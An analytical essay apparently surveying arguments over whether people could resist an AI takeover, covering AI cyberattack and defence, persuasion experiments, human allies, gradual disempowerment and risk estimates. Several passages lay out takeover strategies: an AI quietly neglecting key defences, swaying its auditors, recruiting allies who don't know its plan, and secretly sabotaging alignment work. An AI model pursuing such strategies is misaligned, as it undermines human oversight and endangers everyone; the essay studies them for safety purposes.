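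Attackers can learn from an update where the flaw was, and everyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a much larger scale. The good results from Anthropic's programme don't contradict this, because Mosk could see when companies published fixes but not when their customers installed them. A hospital that updates its software twice a year can become less safe even if the company that makes the software gets better at finding its own mistakes.

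Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the imbalance has deeper causes, and Martin (2026) summarises his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an AI a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defence gives no such signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about critical sectors, where defenders hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, while attackers can use whatever works.

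Chismon's argument explains the results of one set of contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, reported in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). The defenders patched 54% of the flaws, while the attackers got into 28% of the systems. But once the defenders also had to keep the systems running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the sides are equal. The paper also promotes the kind of agent it tested.

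Some kinds of attack are far cheaper to carry out than to defend against. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in code they offer to other people's projects. In that research, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences caught only around 62% of the attempts.

AI attackers have weaknesses for now. In a test by the security company Horizon3, AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Another company found that all ten models it tested could break into a system, but at least half struggled to steal logins and move between systems consistently. Google's analysts say that the attackers' current tools are fast but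 easy to spot. Defenders should use these weaknesses while they last, but they are weak evidence that defences would hold against a superintelligence, which would presumably recognise a decoy.

In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Google's later figures make his report less reassuring, because they show exploits nearly doubling between January and August. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps well-resourced software makers, especially those that get the best model first, and hurts organisations that are slow to install fixes. The main concern in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) is for poorly funded organisations with old computers, which face stronger attackers but can't adopt AI defences, and for countries that another state could cut off from the best models.

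An attacker will look for these weak points. One is enough for theft or blackmail, but a takeover needs many targets to fail. Suppose there are 100 cities, each with a 90% chance of falling to a cyberattack. If their defences fail independently, the chance that all 100 fall is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, and on average around ten cities survive. If they all run the same software, one flaw could open every city, and the chance that all of them fall could be close to 90%. Buterin's second precondition therefore depends as much on the variety of the defences as on their quality.

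### Who would build the defences

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, answered Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He sees no contradiction between miraculous medicine and feeble defences. He imagines that during 2028 the leading AIs and their companies buy, join or crush their competitors, so almost all new technology comes from OpenBrain, DeepCent and their AIs, which can sabotage anything that would get in their way. He acknowledges that the scenario doesn't spell this out, so Buterin could hardly have taken it into account. But it is a serious answer, because an untrustworthy source could supply good medicines and poor defences.

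It also undermines Buterin's plan for resisting manipulation. He wants people to have a loyal AI on their own devices that warns them of attempts to deceive them online. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. Anyone targeted by a highly persuasive AI would then have the help of one only slightly less capable. If time is short, he would start with politicians, civil servants and the programmers at important companies. Kokotajlo replies that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's AIs might be clever enough to expose OpenBrain's, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese AI.

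The two men also disagree about how far defenders could lag behind the attacking AI and still win. Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that a friendly superintelligence could help people prepare quickly enough. But he thinks defenders six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find an attack they hadn't considered. The researcher Tom Davidson objected in the comments that factories and robots take years to build, so a six-month delay seems tolerable.

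A six-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If the abilities of both AIs double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as a rival six months behind. If they double every year, it is only about 1.4 times as capable. Davidson has a point about physical defences such as air filters, but a much smarter AI might find a way around them. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, as some roughly did in 2026. Even then, at least one would need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning it to set a company back more than three months.

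Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back defensive research without being noticed. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising projects and have human experts write their own list. If the experts listed a good idea that the AI had left out, it would look suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could run plenty of showy defence projects and neglect the few that would stop a takeover. Some employees would suspect this but couldn't convince enough of the others. He compared them to members of the public who want OpenAI to limit its own power but can't make it do so.

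Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that a whole company determined to get good defences would have far more leverage than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had pictured OpenBrain's leaders trusting the AI and worrying about China and terrorists instead. This part of the dispute is therefore about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough of the AI to check it.

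Kokotajlo points out that even if France did everything right and its power grid survived the cyberattack, it would still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He thinks good defences could prevent a sudden, complete victory for the AI but not its eventual victory in a war. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the attack in *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues kept simple partly to save words. These are substantial concessions about extinction, because a messy war is much more likely to leave survivors in well-defended places, but they matter less for takeover.

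He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing who builds the defences, when, and why the AI can't stop them. That is a reasonable request. *My response to AI 2027* explains why the defences should be possible but doesn't set out such a sequence of events.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a simpler complaint in the same discussion. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions some had developed while talking to chatbots. Anthropic's programme for cyberdefenders provided a partial counterexample the following year, because it gave some defenders a powerful model before attackers had anything comparable. But this depended on a decision by Anthropic, which could have sold the model to everyone instead.

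### Security against something smarter

Most of this argument assumes that only an AI can hold off another AI of similar ability. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Michael Vermeer, who studied last-resort countermeasures for RAND, and his colleague Chad Heitzenrater suggest that some defences might work however intelligent the attacker is, because they rest on mathematics or physics. They present this as a hypothesis to test and don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

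In one thought experiment, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. As AIvan becomes more capable, they take their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and switch to encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Without the key, the encrypted text could equally stand for any message of that length, so no amount of intelligence can decode it.

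The mathematics of encryption is sound, but a spy would normally try to steal the key. Keeping a computer off the internet has failed against human attackers, most famously when the Stuxnet worm reached the isolated computers that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI might also try to persuade somebody to let it in, so they would require several people to approve anything sensitive. If three guards each have an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. But if a fake emergency that fools one guard would also fool the other two, the chance stays near 10%.

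The broader aim of these defences is to make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice. That is sensible but difficult, because so many things need protection. An attacker could look for a way in through weapons, water and food supplies, power stations or cars, and much of the equipment involved is old and connected to the internet. Securing all of it would take years and need support from officials, many of whom doubt that an AI takeover is possible. An AI might also use a weapon that nobody has thought of, just as a general in 1900 would not have thought of the atomic bomb.

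But a hardened target resists any attacker, whether it is a misaligned AI, a terrorist with a downloaded model or a company trying to seize power. Alignment doesn't offer this, because a careless or malicious person can train the good behaviour out of a model they have downloaded. Governments can also justify the cost of hardening without believing in an AI takeover. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself more resilient whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the AI race or restrict it. Britain is planning a national cyberdefence run by AI, which Computer Weekly describes as a system of agents that find weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention. But according to Chismon, nobody yet knows how to make it safe enough to let agents act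 on their own like this.

### Spreading AI widely

If defence fails mainly when one AI gets far ahead, then keeping powerful AI in a few hands could itself be dangerous, as Buterin concludes. He wants capable AI to spread widely, including through models that anyone can download. He also wants governments to "armor the sheep", by which he means making people and buildings harder to hurt instead of watching everyone in search of attackers. A powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it against the people it was supposed to protect. Defences such as air filters are harder to misuse in this way.

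Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models carries risks and that a single dominant AI isn't the only way forward, but he disagrees about the sheep. He says societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy, though it may be acceptable if weaker ones aren't. He would prefer international regulation of the most advanced AI.

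Attackers can download open models too, and the results of Anthropic's programme support giving defenders a head start over releasing a model to everyone at once. Some of the benefit reached organisations outside the programme. Mosk found that independent researchers who had specialised in the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. But whoever chooses the first recipients also decides who stays vulnerable, and Anthropic, a private company, chose mostly American ones.

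Defenders may not always need the strongest model. In some of the tests reported in *Certifying Ghosts*, a small model that a company can run on its own computers defended systems as well as a leading one. If that holds up in independent tests, governments could spread good defensive tools without spreading the most dangerous abilities. Buterin also supports slowing frontier AI development, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no military exemption.

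Having many AIs also helps only if they don't share a blind spot. Abram Demski, another commenter on Buterin's essay, expected that even thousands of companies would train their models in similar ways.

### What individuals can do

The most useful precautions against today's AI attackers are ordinary ones. According to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, many attacks by AI agents still succeed through basic security gaps. Installing updates on the day they appear matters more now that software can turn an update into an attack on its own. Using a different password for each account also helps, since the AI models that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 often got into systems with exposed login details. People who rely on an AI for important decisions can ask a second one from another company, although both may make the same mistakes.

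Protecting oneself from a pandemic is harder. Of Buterin's three measures, quarantine mainly protects other people, so someone acting alone benefits only from the other two, whose factors of 4 and 1.5 give a sixfold reduction. In a simple model where each case initially leads to 15 more and nobody else takes precautions, these two measures lower that person's chance of infection from nearly 100% to 1 − e^(−15/6), or about 92%. If each case initially leads to 3 more, they lower it from about 94% to about 38%. A bunker might protect someone better for a while, but in *AI 2027* drones hunt down the few people who survive in bunkers.

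Individuals can do more by improving the places they share. Someone who persuades a school or an office to clean its air protects everyone in the building, including people who would never have bought their own filter.

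## How people could be persuaded, divided or made dependent

A kill switch helps against an AI only if whoever holds it wants to use it. An AI might talk people out of resisting, recruit some of them against the rest, or make itself so useful that switching it off would hurt more than leaving it on. People could then be busy and determined and still never resist together. Critics of takeover stories tend to assume that "humanity" would all be on the same side, as the participants were in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

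### How well AI persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. Afterwards, participants rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

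The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best in most groups could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI models still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
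| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

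Most of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AIs wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AIs reply at human length and speed, the AIs did no better than the coached debaters, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as much as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

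In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. Those who talked to canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, gave 7 pence more.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AIs' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers made a detectable difference.

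Persuading somebody to give 21 pence to a children's charity is very different from persuading them not to defend their children. The participants were paid volunteers with little to lose, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. During a takeover, neighbours, journalists and perhaps rival AIs would argue against the AI, and people could check what it told them against what they saw in the street. Outside a paid study, few people would spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's messages. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that an AI could persuade eight billion people to surrender.

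But an AI could persuade people that the danger is years away, or that a foreign government is behind the latest cyberattack, without having to persuade anybody to die. Those claims are closer to the policy opinions that changed in the experiments. It might also need to persuade only a few people. The committee in *AI 2027* split six to four. If each of its ten members independently had a 50% chance of voting to keep using the misaligned model, there would be a 38% chance of six or more such votes. Raising each member's chance to 60% would make it 63%. This is only an illustration, because a ten-point shift in someone's opinion isn't the same as a ten-point shift in how likely they are to vote for something. Even if the effect mostly wore off within ten months, it could still influence a vote held the same afternoon.

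Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar worry, that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it. Their results with slowed-down AIs suggest that officials could take the simple precaution of insisting on short written advice, taking time to check it, and having somebody argue against it. That would remove the AI's advantage in speed, though a much more capable AI could have other advantages. Personal AI advisers might also help if they were loyal, but nobody knows how to make them loyal.

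### Why some people might help

The simplest way for an AI to get human allies is to pay them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects the spread of AI to create an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on it, including employees of AI companies and of the firms that serve them. He imagines an "AI-resistance movement" opposing them, made up of people who have lost their jobs or their independence. The loyalists could help a takeover just by opposing anything that threatened their income, even if they didn't want a takeover or know that one was under way.

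Something like this has already happened on a small scale. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff were defending a chief executive and a valuable company, not a machine, but the board still couldn't uphold a decision it had the legal right to make.

Other people might help an AI because they share its aims, or think they do. Some already believe that AIs deserve rights, or that it would be fine for AIs to take over from humans. A rebel group or a struggling political party might accept an AI's help just to win. States face the same temptation on a larger scale, since the rivalry that makes it hard for them to agree to halt AI development also gives each government a reason to arm its own AI.

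Five years before *AI 2027*, its lead writer, Kokotajlo, looked for historical cases of small groups that had conquered large societies. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) suggests imagining a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and the figures that follow are his.

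Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, while the Aztec empire had several million people. On the way to its capital, Tenochtitlán, he fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the city rose and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, where people had already been considering rebellion, and from there started a general uprising. Smallpox meanwhile killed people on all sides. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so around 99% of his army was local. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

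The Tlaxcalans took a chance to defeat a powerful enemy, which was reasonable given what they knew, and nobody else in this story behaved like an NPC either.

Suspicion may not prevent such an alliance. Suppose a faction gets 20 by staying out of a conflict and has a 60% chance of winning if it joins an AI's side. Winning is worth 100 if the AI keeps its promises, while losing or being betrayed after a win is worth nothing. If b is the chance of betrayal, joining is worth 60(1 − b) on average, which is more than 20 whenever b is below two thirds. A faction could therefore join even if it thinks betrayal is more likely than not, and if enough factions do so, the AI gets an army despite their distrust.

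Critics can point to several differences, most often disease. After objections from Matthew Barnett and others, Kokotajlo conceded that such conquests might only work in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, a Portuguese commander who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, faced enemies with guns of their own, and had no help from plague or civil war. But he wanted only ports, which is far less than an AI would need.

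A bigger difference from Cortés is that people build AI systems, can test them, and supply the electricity they run on. An AI depends on its human allies for repairs and power until it has robots to replace them, so those allies could bargain harder than the Tlaxcalans did or withdraw their help. People also know how the conquest of Mexico ended. The Incas badly misjudged Francisco Pizarro when he used a similar plan against their emperor in 1532. Kokotajlo guesses that this was because they had no experience of such encounters, while the Spaniards had plenty. No AI has any experience of conquest, although he thinks greater intelligence might make up for that.

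Human allies could also inform on an AI. If an AI had 20 accomplices who knew its plan, and each independently had a 5% chance of informing on it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would. The safest allies for an AI are therefore people who don't know its plan, such as contractors who think an ordinary company is paying them, or generals who think they are preparing for war with China.

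The comparison is better evidence for takeover than for extinction. The Spaniards wanted labourers and subjects, so they had a reason to keep the Tlaxcalans alive. An AI with enough robots might have no such reason to keep its human allies alive.

### Handing over control step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without an attack or a scheming AI. Societies look after people partly because they need people's work and judgement. If machines become better and cheaper at nearly everything, that reason gradually weakens.

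A company that gives a job to AI cuts its costs, and its competitors follow. Later they hand over management as well, because waiting for human approval is slow. After 20 years, a company that grew 5% a year faster by doing this would be 2.7 times the size of a more cautious rival that started at the same size. As jobs disappeared, people would lose their wages and their power to strike.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives them a reason to listen to voters. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies and used machines for policing would have less reason to. Politicians might still sign the laws, but they would rely on AI to write them and even to explain what the law is. In Jedlička's summary, such a state would work efficiently but leave no room for democratic participation.

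AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and keep many of them company. In the past, a culture couldn't last if its beliefs stopped its members from working. Once machines do the work, that no longer limits the spread of harmful ideas, including the idea that people should hand over power as fast as possible. Changes in the economy, culture and law then make each other easier. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying, popular culture can make the results seem normal, and new laws can remove the remaining requirements for human involvement.

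Refusing to adopt AI early on costs money and seems pointless, because the harm is still slight and one company's refusal changes nothing. By the time the harm is obvious, hospitals and food supplies may depend on the AI systems people want to remove. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi calls this gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers learn to align AI with its users, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

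Jedlička makes the passivity objection to this argument in detail. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and reduce people to "relatively static onlookers". Real societies react to what they think is coming. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites. He expects serious conflict before AI can run everything, and uses the term "social singularity" for such a break when the mere expectation of superhuman AI sets it off.

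He is right that a quiet slide is unlikely. But the machine-breakers failed to get rid of the factories' looms. The writers won some limits on AI because the studios still needed writers. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on anyone. These examples suggest that resistance is likely, and that it has a better chance of succeeding if it comes early, while people's work is still needed.

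Jedlička also doubts, with good reason, that disempowerment would be global, since Europe, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently. A country that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible, unless it fell so far behind its neighbours that they could dictate to it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a different reply, which is that people would still own things. If AIs earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to the humans who own them. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers could push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which culture sells. The likely result would be a small group of extremely powerful humans. The essay's rough guess is that everyone being disempowered despite alignment being solved is about a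 tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Rule by a few billionaires and officials might not feel much better to most people, but it wouldn't be an AI takeover. However, the reply assumes that owners would still control what they own. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, imagines a small group of "legacy humans" who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but neither produce anything nor make the decisions. If that economy were a thousand times larger, today's entire world output would be 0.1% of the total. Keeping everyone comfortable would cost very little, as Duvenaud acknowledges, but the owners would have no obvious way to insist on it.

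He compares them to kings who owned everything on paper and became figureheads. But the English kings noticed they were losing power and resisted, as critics would expect, and they still lost it. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and beheaded him, and James II fled the country.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers perhaps the best reply, which is that a slow problem gives people time to study it as it develops and respond better than they could today. A few dozen people run the leading companies and states, and none of them wants to be powerless. With truthful AI advisers, they should see what is coming and be able to agree on limits. Voters could also still get laws passed if a large majority cared enough.

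The same essay then tries to make the scenario more plausible, and its author finds the result more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading companies compete, people prefer AIs that flatter them to AIs that warn them, and those who refuse to use untrustworthy systems own a shrinking share of the economy. The scenario requires AIs that don't seek power but don't quite serve people either. That condition may not last, since people would set millions of AIs to work on improving alignment. Those AIs would either make progress or secretly sabotage the work, in which case the problem would again be an ordinary takeover by scheming AI.

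Delegating work to AI also doesn't disempower people as long as they can take the work back. Governments could test this by running a hospital or tax office without AI for one day a year, for instance. If the drill became impossible, they would learn that they had lost the ability to do that work themselves while they still had other powers. Critics can therefore answer the argument from dependence fairly well for the early stages of dependence, but hardly at all for the late ones.

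People who raise the NPC objection have a better answer to mass persuasion, because its measured effects are modest, fade within months, and have not been tested when people face an obvious threat to their lives. Division is the hardest problem for them to answer. Cortés's allies were brave, well organised and fighting for their own freedom, but all of that helped him, and more active people would have given him a larger army.

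## How risk estimates count human resistance

Most careful estimates of the danger from AI already include a chance that people fight back, even if the final number doesn't show it. Several writers have broken their estimates into steps, so readers can adjust the step where people respond and see how much the total changes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070. Each figure assumes that the premises before it are true:

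1. People become able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people deploy do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
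5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without revising the six figures.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that people fail to correct the AI. By then it would have done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, so the whole world would know that something was wrong. He gives people a 60% chance of stopping it at that point. If they had no chance, his total risk estimate would be 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.95, or about 13%, which is more than double his actual estimate.

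He also counts how people respond to earlier warning shots. He expects a good number of these before any trillion-dollar disaster, so the fourth premise can be true only if people react to them inadequately. Setting that premise to 100% as well would raise the total to about 20%. That increase overstates the effect of human action, because part of his doubt about the fourth premise is that the AIs may have limited abilities or short-term goals. The third premise also includes some human caution, since he expects lawsuits, regulation and fear for their own safety to discourage developers from using systems they don't trust.

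Carlsmith thinks a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans that would seem out of the question in calmer times. People have avoided cloning humans, and several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s. Carlsmith's estimate does account for human resistance, though a critic can reasonably argue that 60% is too low. The AI breaches of 2026 were the sort of early warning he expected, but they did far too little damage to test his fifth premise.

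### A 2.6% estimate and its near-misses

A philosophy blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put the risk at 2.6%, about half of Carlsmith's original figure. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply, in which he restated the blogger's five stages in terms the blogger accepted. Each stage is a way for people to escape, and each figure assumes that the earlier ways have failed:

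1. Nobody ever builds AIs that could decide to seize power (10%).
2. Ordinary training makes those AIs safe enough (70%).
3. Better alignment methods do (70%).
4. People catch the AIs doing something frightening, shut them down, and ban them worldwide until somebody solves alignment (60%).
5. Advanced AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The total covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

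The fourth stage covers decisive near-misses. Removing it would raise the estimate from 2.6% to 6.5%, while removing the two alignment stages instead would raise it to about 29%. The blogger is therefore optimistic mainly because he expects training to work. His faith in people's reactions matters much less, so the 2.6% is poor evidence that humanity would fight back.

Harms thinks 60% is far too high for the near-miss stage. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban a technology that already exists, more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, all five happen about a third of the time. Replacing the 60% with that figure raises the blogger's total to 4.4%, a smaller change than one might expect from such a heated exchange.

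They also disagree about how people would react. When Harms asked for the mildest incident that would be enough, the blogger suggested the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, and cited the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms pointed out that the world didn't close all its nuclear plants and is still building new ones. He expects that if an AI released a biological weapon, governments would shut down civilian research and spend heavily on state-controlled projects, racing one another. People would then be responding vigorously, but in a way that left the danger in place or made it worse.

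He also objects to the stage in which the blogger counts an escape from takeover. By the fourth stage, people have already built an AI that could seize power, so the AI in a near-miss must be strong enough to count as dangerous but weak enough to catch. The blogger can reply that the near-miss would come from a weaker predecessor. But if people then banned stronger AI before anyone built it, the escape would belong in the first stage. Either stage can include the ban, as long as the blogger counts it only once.

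### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, think that people who dismiss the danger should have to say how humanity gets through. They describe four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
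- **Oversight:** some AIs do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

A technical plateau requires almost no human action. Critics who say that somebody would stop dangerous AI from being built have in mind a cultural plateau, which depends entirely on people. Of the four, oversight is the closest to fighting back. Alignment depends mainly on developers, although Cappelen and colleagues suggest that everyone else could help by treating AIs well, which would give the AIs less reason for conflict.

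They calculate the risk for several imaginary forecasters, who each estimate every story's chance of success if the previous ones have failed. The table below adds a final column showing what each forecaster's risk would be if a ban and oversight were both certain to fail.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction | Risk with no ban or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
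| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 45% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 76% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The moderate optimist's risk estimate quadruples without human action, while the pessimist's rises by less than a quarter, because the pessimist already expected little from people. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four stories a 5% to 25% chance. That forecaster's risk should run from about 32% to 81%, but the paper gives 24% for the lower end, which is the result for five stories.

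These figures are hard to compare with Carlsmith's, partly because Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead. Over such a long period, even excellent oversight may fail. Oversight with a 99.9% chance of working in any given year, independently of other years, would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. AI might help people improve their safeguards faster than the danger grows, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when the danger gets ahead. A ban would also have to last for those few thousand years.

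They also define survival generously. Extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices all count as destruction. But if AIs ran the world's governments and left people plenty of freedom in their private lives, humanity would count as having survived. That would still be a takeover, so even a very low estimate of the risk by this method wouldn't mean people were likely to stay in charge.

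Cappelen and colleagues think a ban is most likely to follow an accident. People would have to see clearly that an AI had caused it and that no simple repair would prevent another. Bigger accidents are more persuasive but less common. Suppose a small accident has a 90% chance of happening and a 2% chance of leading to a ban if it does, a serious one has chances of 30% and 30%, and an enormous one has chances of 2% and 95%. The small and enormous accidents would each add a little under 2 percentage points to the chance of a ban, while the serious one would add 9. With these invented numbers, a ban is most likely to come from the serious accident, which is bad enough to frighten governments and still fairly likely to happen.

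### The dispute over multiplying

All three estimates multiply a series of probabilities, a method that people who expect disaster tend to distrust. The blogger used it to argue against near-certainty about extinction. If each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five go wrong is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. Anyone who is almost sure of extinction must therefore be extremely confident about every stage.

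Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms lists three mistakes it involves. People don't change their minds enough as they imagine each stage coming true, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. The same method can also make extinction look likely. Someone who splits the next century into years, and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one, will calculate a 63% chance of being wiped out.

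The blogger replies that he made each figure conditional on the failure of the earlier stages. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when several things all have to be true. His arithmetic is correct if the conditional figures are correct, but those figures are hard to estimate properly.

Harms's own five conditions for a successful near-miss show why. Suppose that in half of possible worlds governments are alert and trust one another, and each condition has a 95% chance of being met. In the other half they are complacent and hostile, and each has a 65% chance. The average for every condition is 80%, as Harms assumed. But the chance of meeting all five is

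0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ = 39% + 6% = 45%,

not 33%. A world that meets the first four is probably one of the alert ones, so its chance of meeting the fifth is about 90%. If the same fact about the world decided all five, the chance would stay at 80%. Harms's objection to multiplying therefore applies to his own calculation as well, and in this case it favours the people who expect resistance to work.

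The same reasoning can raise the blogger's estimate. Harms objects that some of the blogger's hopes for better alignment methods rely on more training, although the third stage assumes that ordinary training has failed. If that failure means alignment is harder than expected, the third stage's chance of success should be below 70%. Lowering it to 30% raises the total risk from 2.6% to 6%.

One success can also make another less likely. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. The city's destruction might have led to a ban, but because the city is unharmed, nobody bans anything, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the system and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues want people to prepare to turn the accidents that do occur into restrictions on the whole industry. They don't suggest causing accidents or letting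 every one happen.

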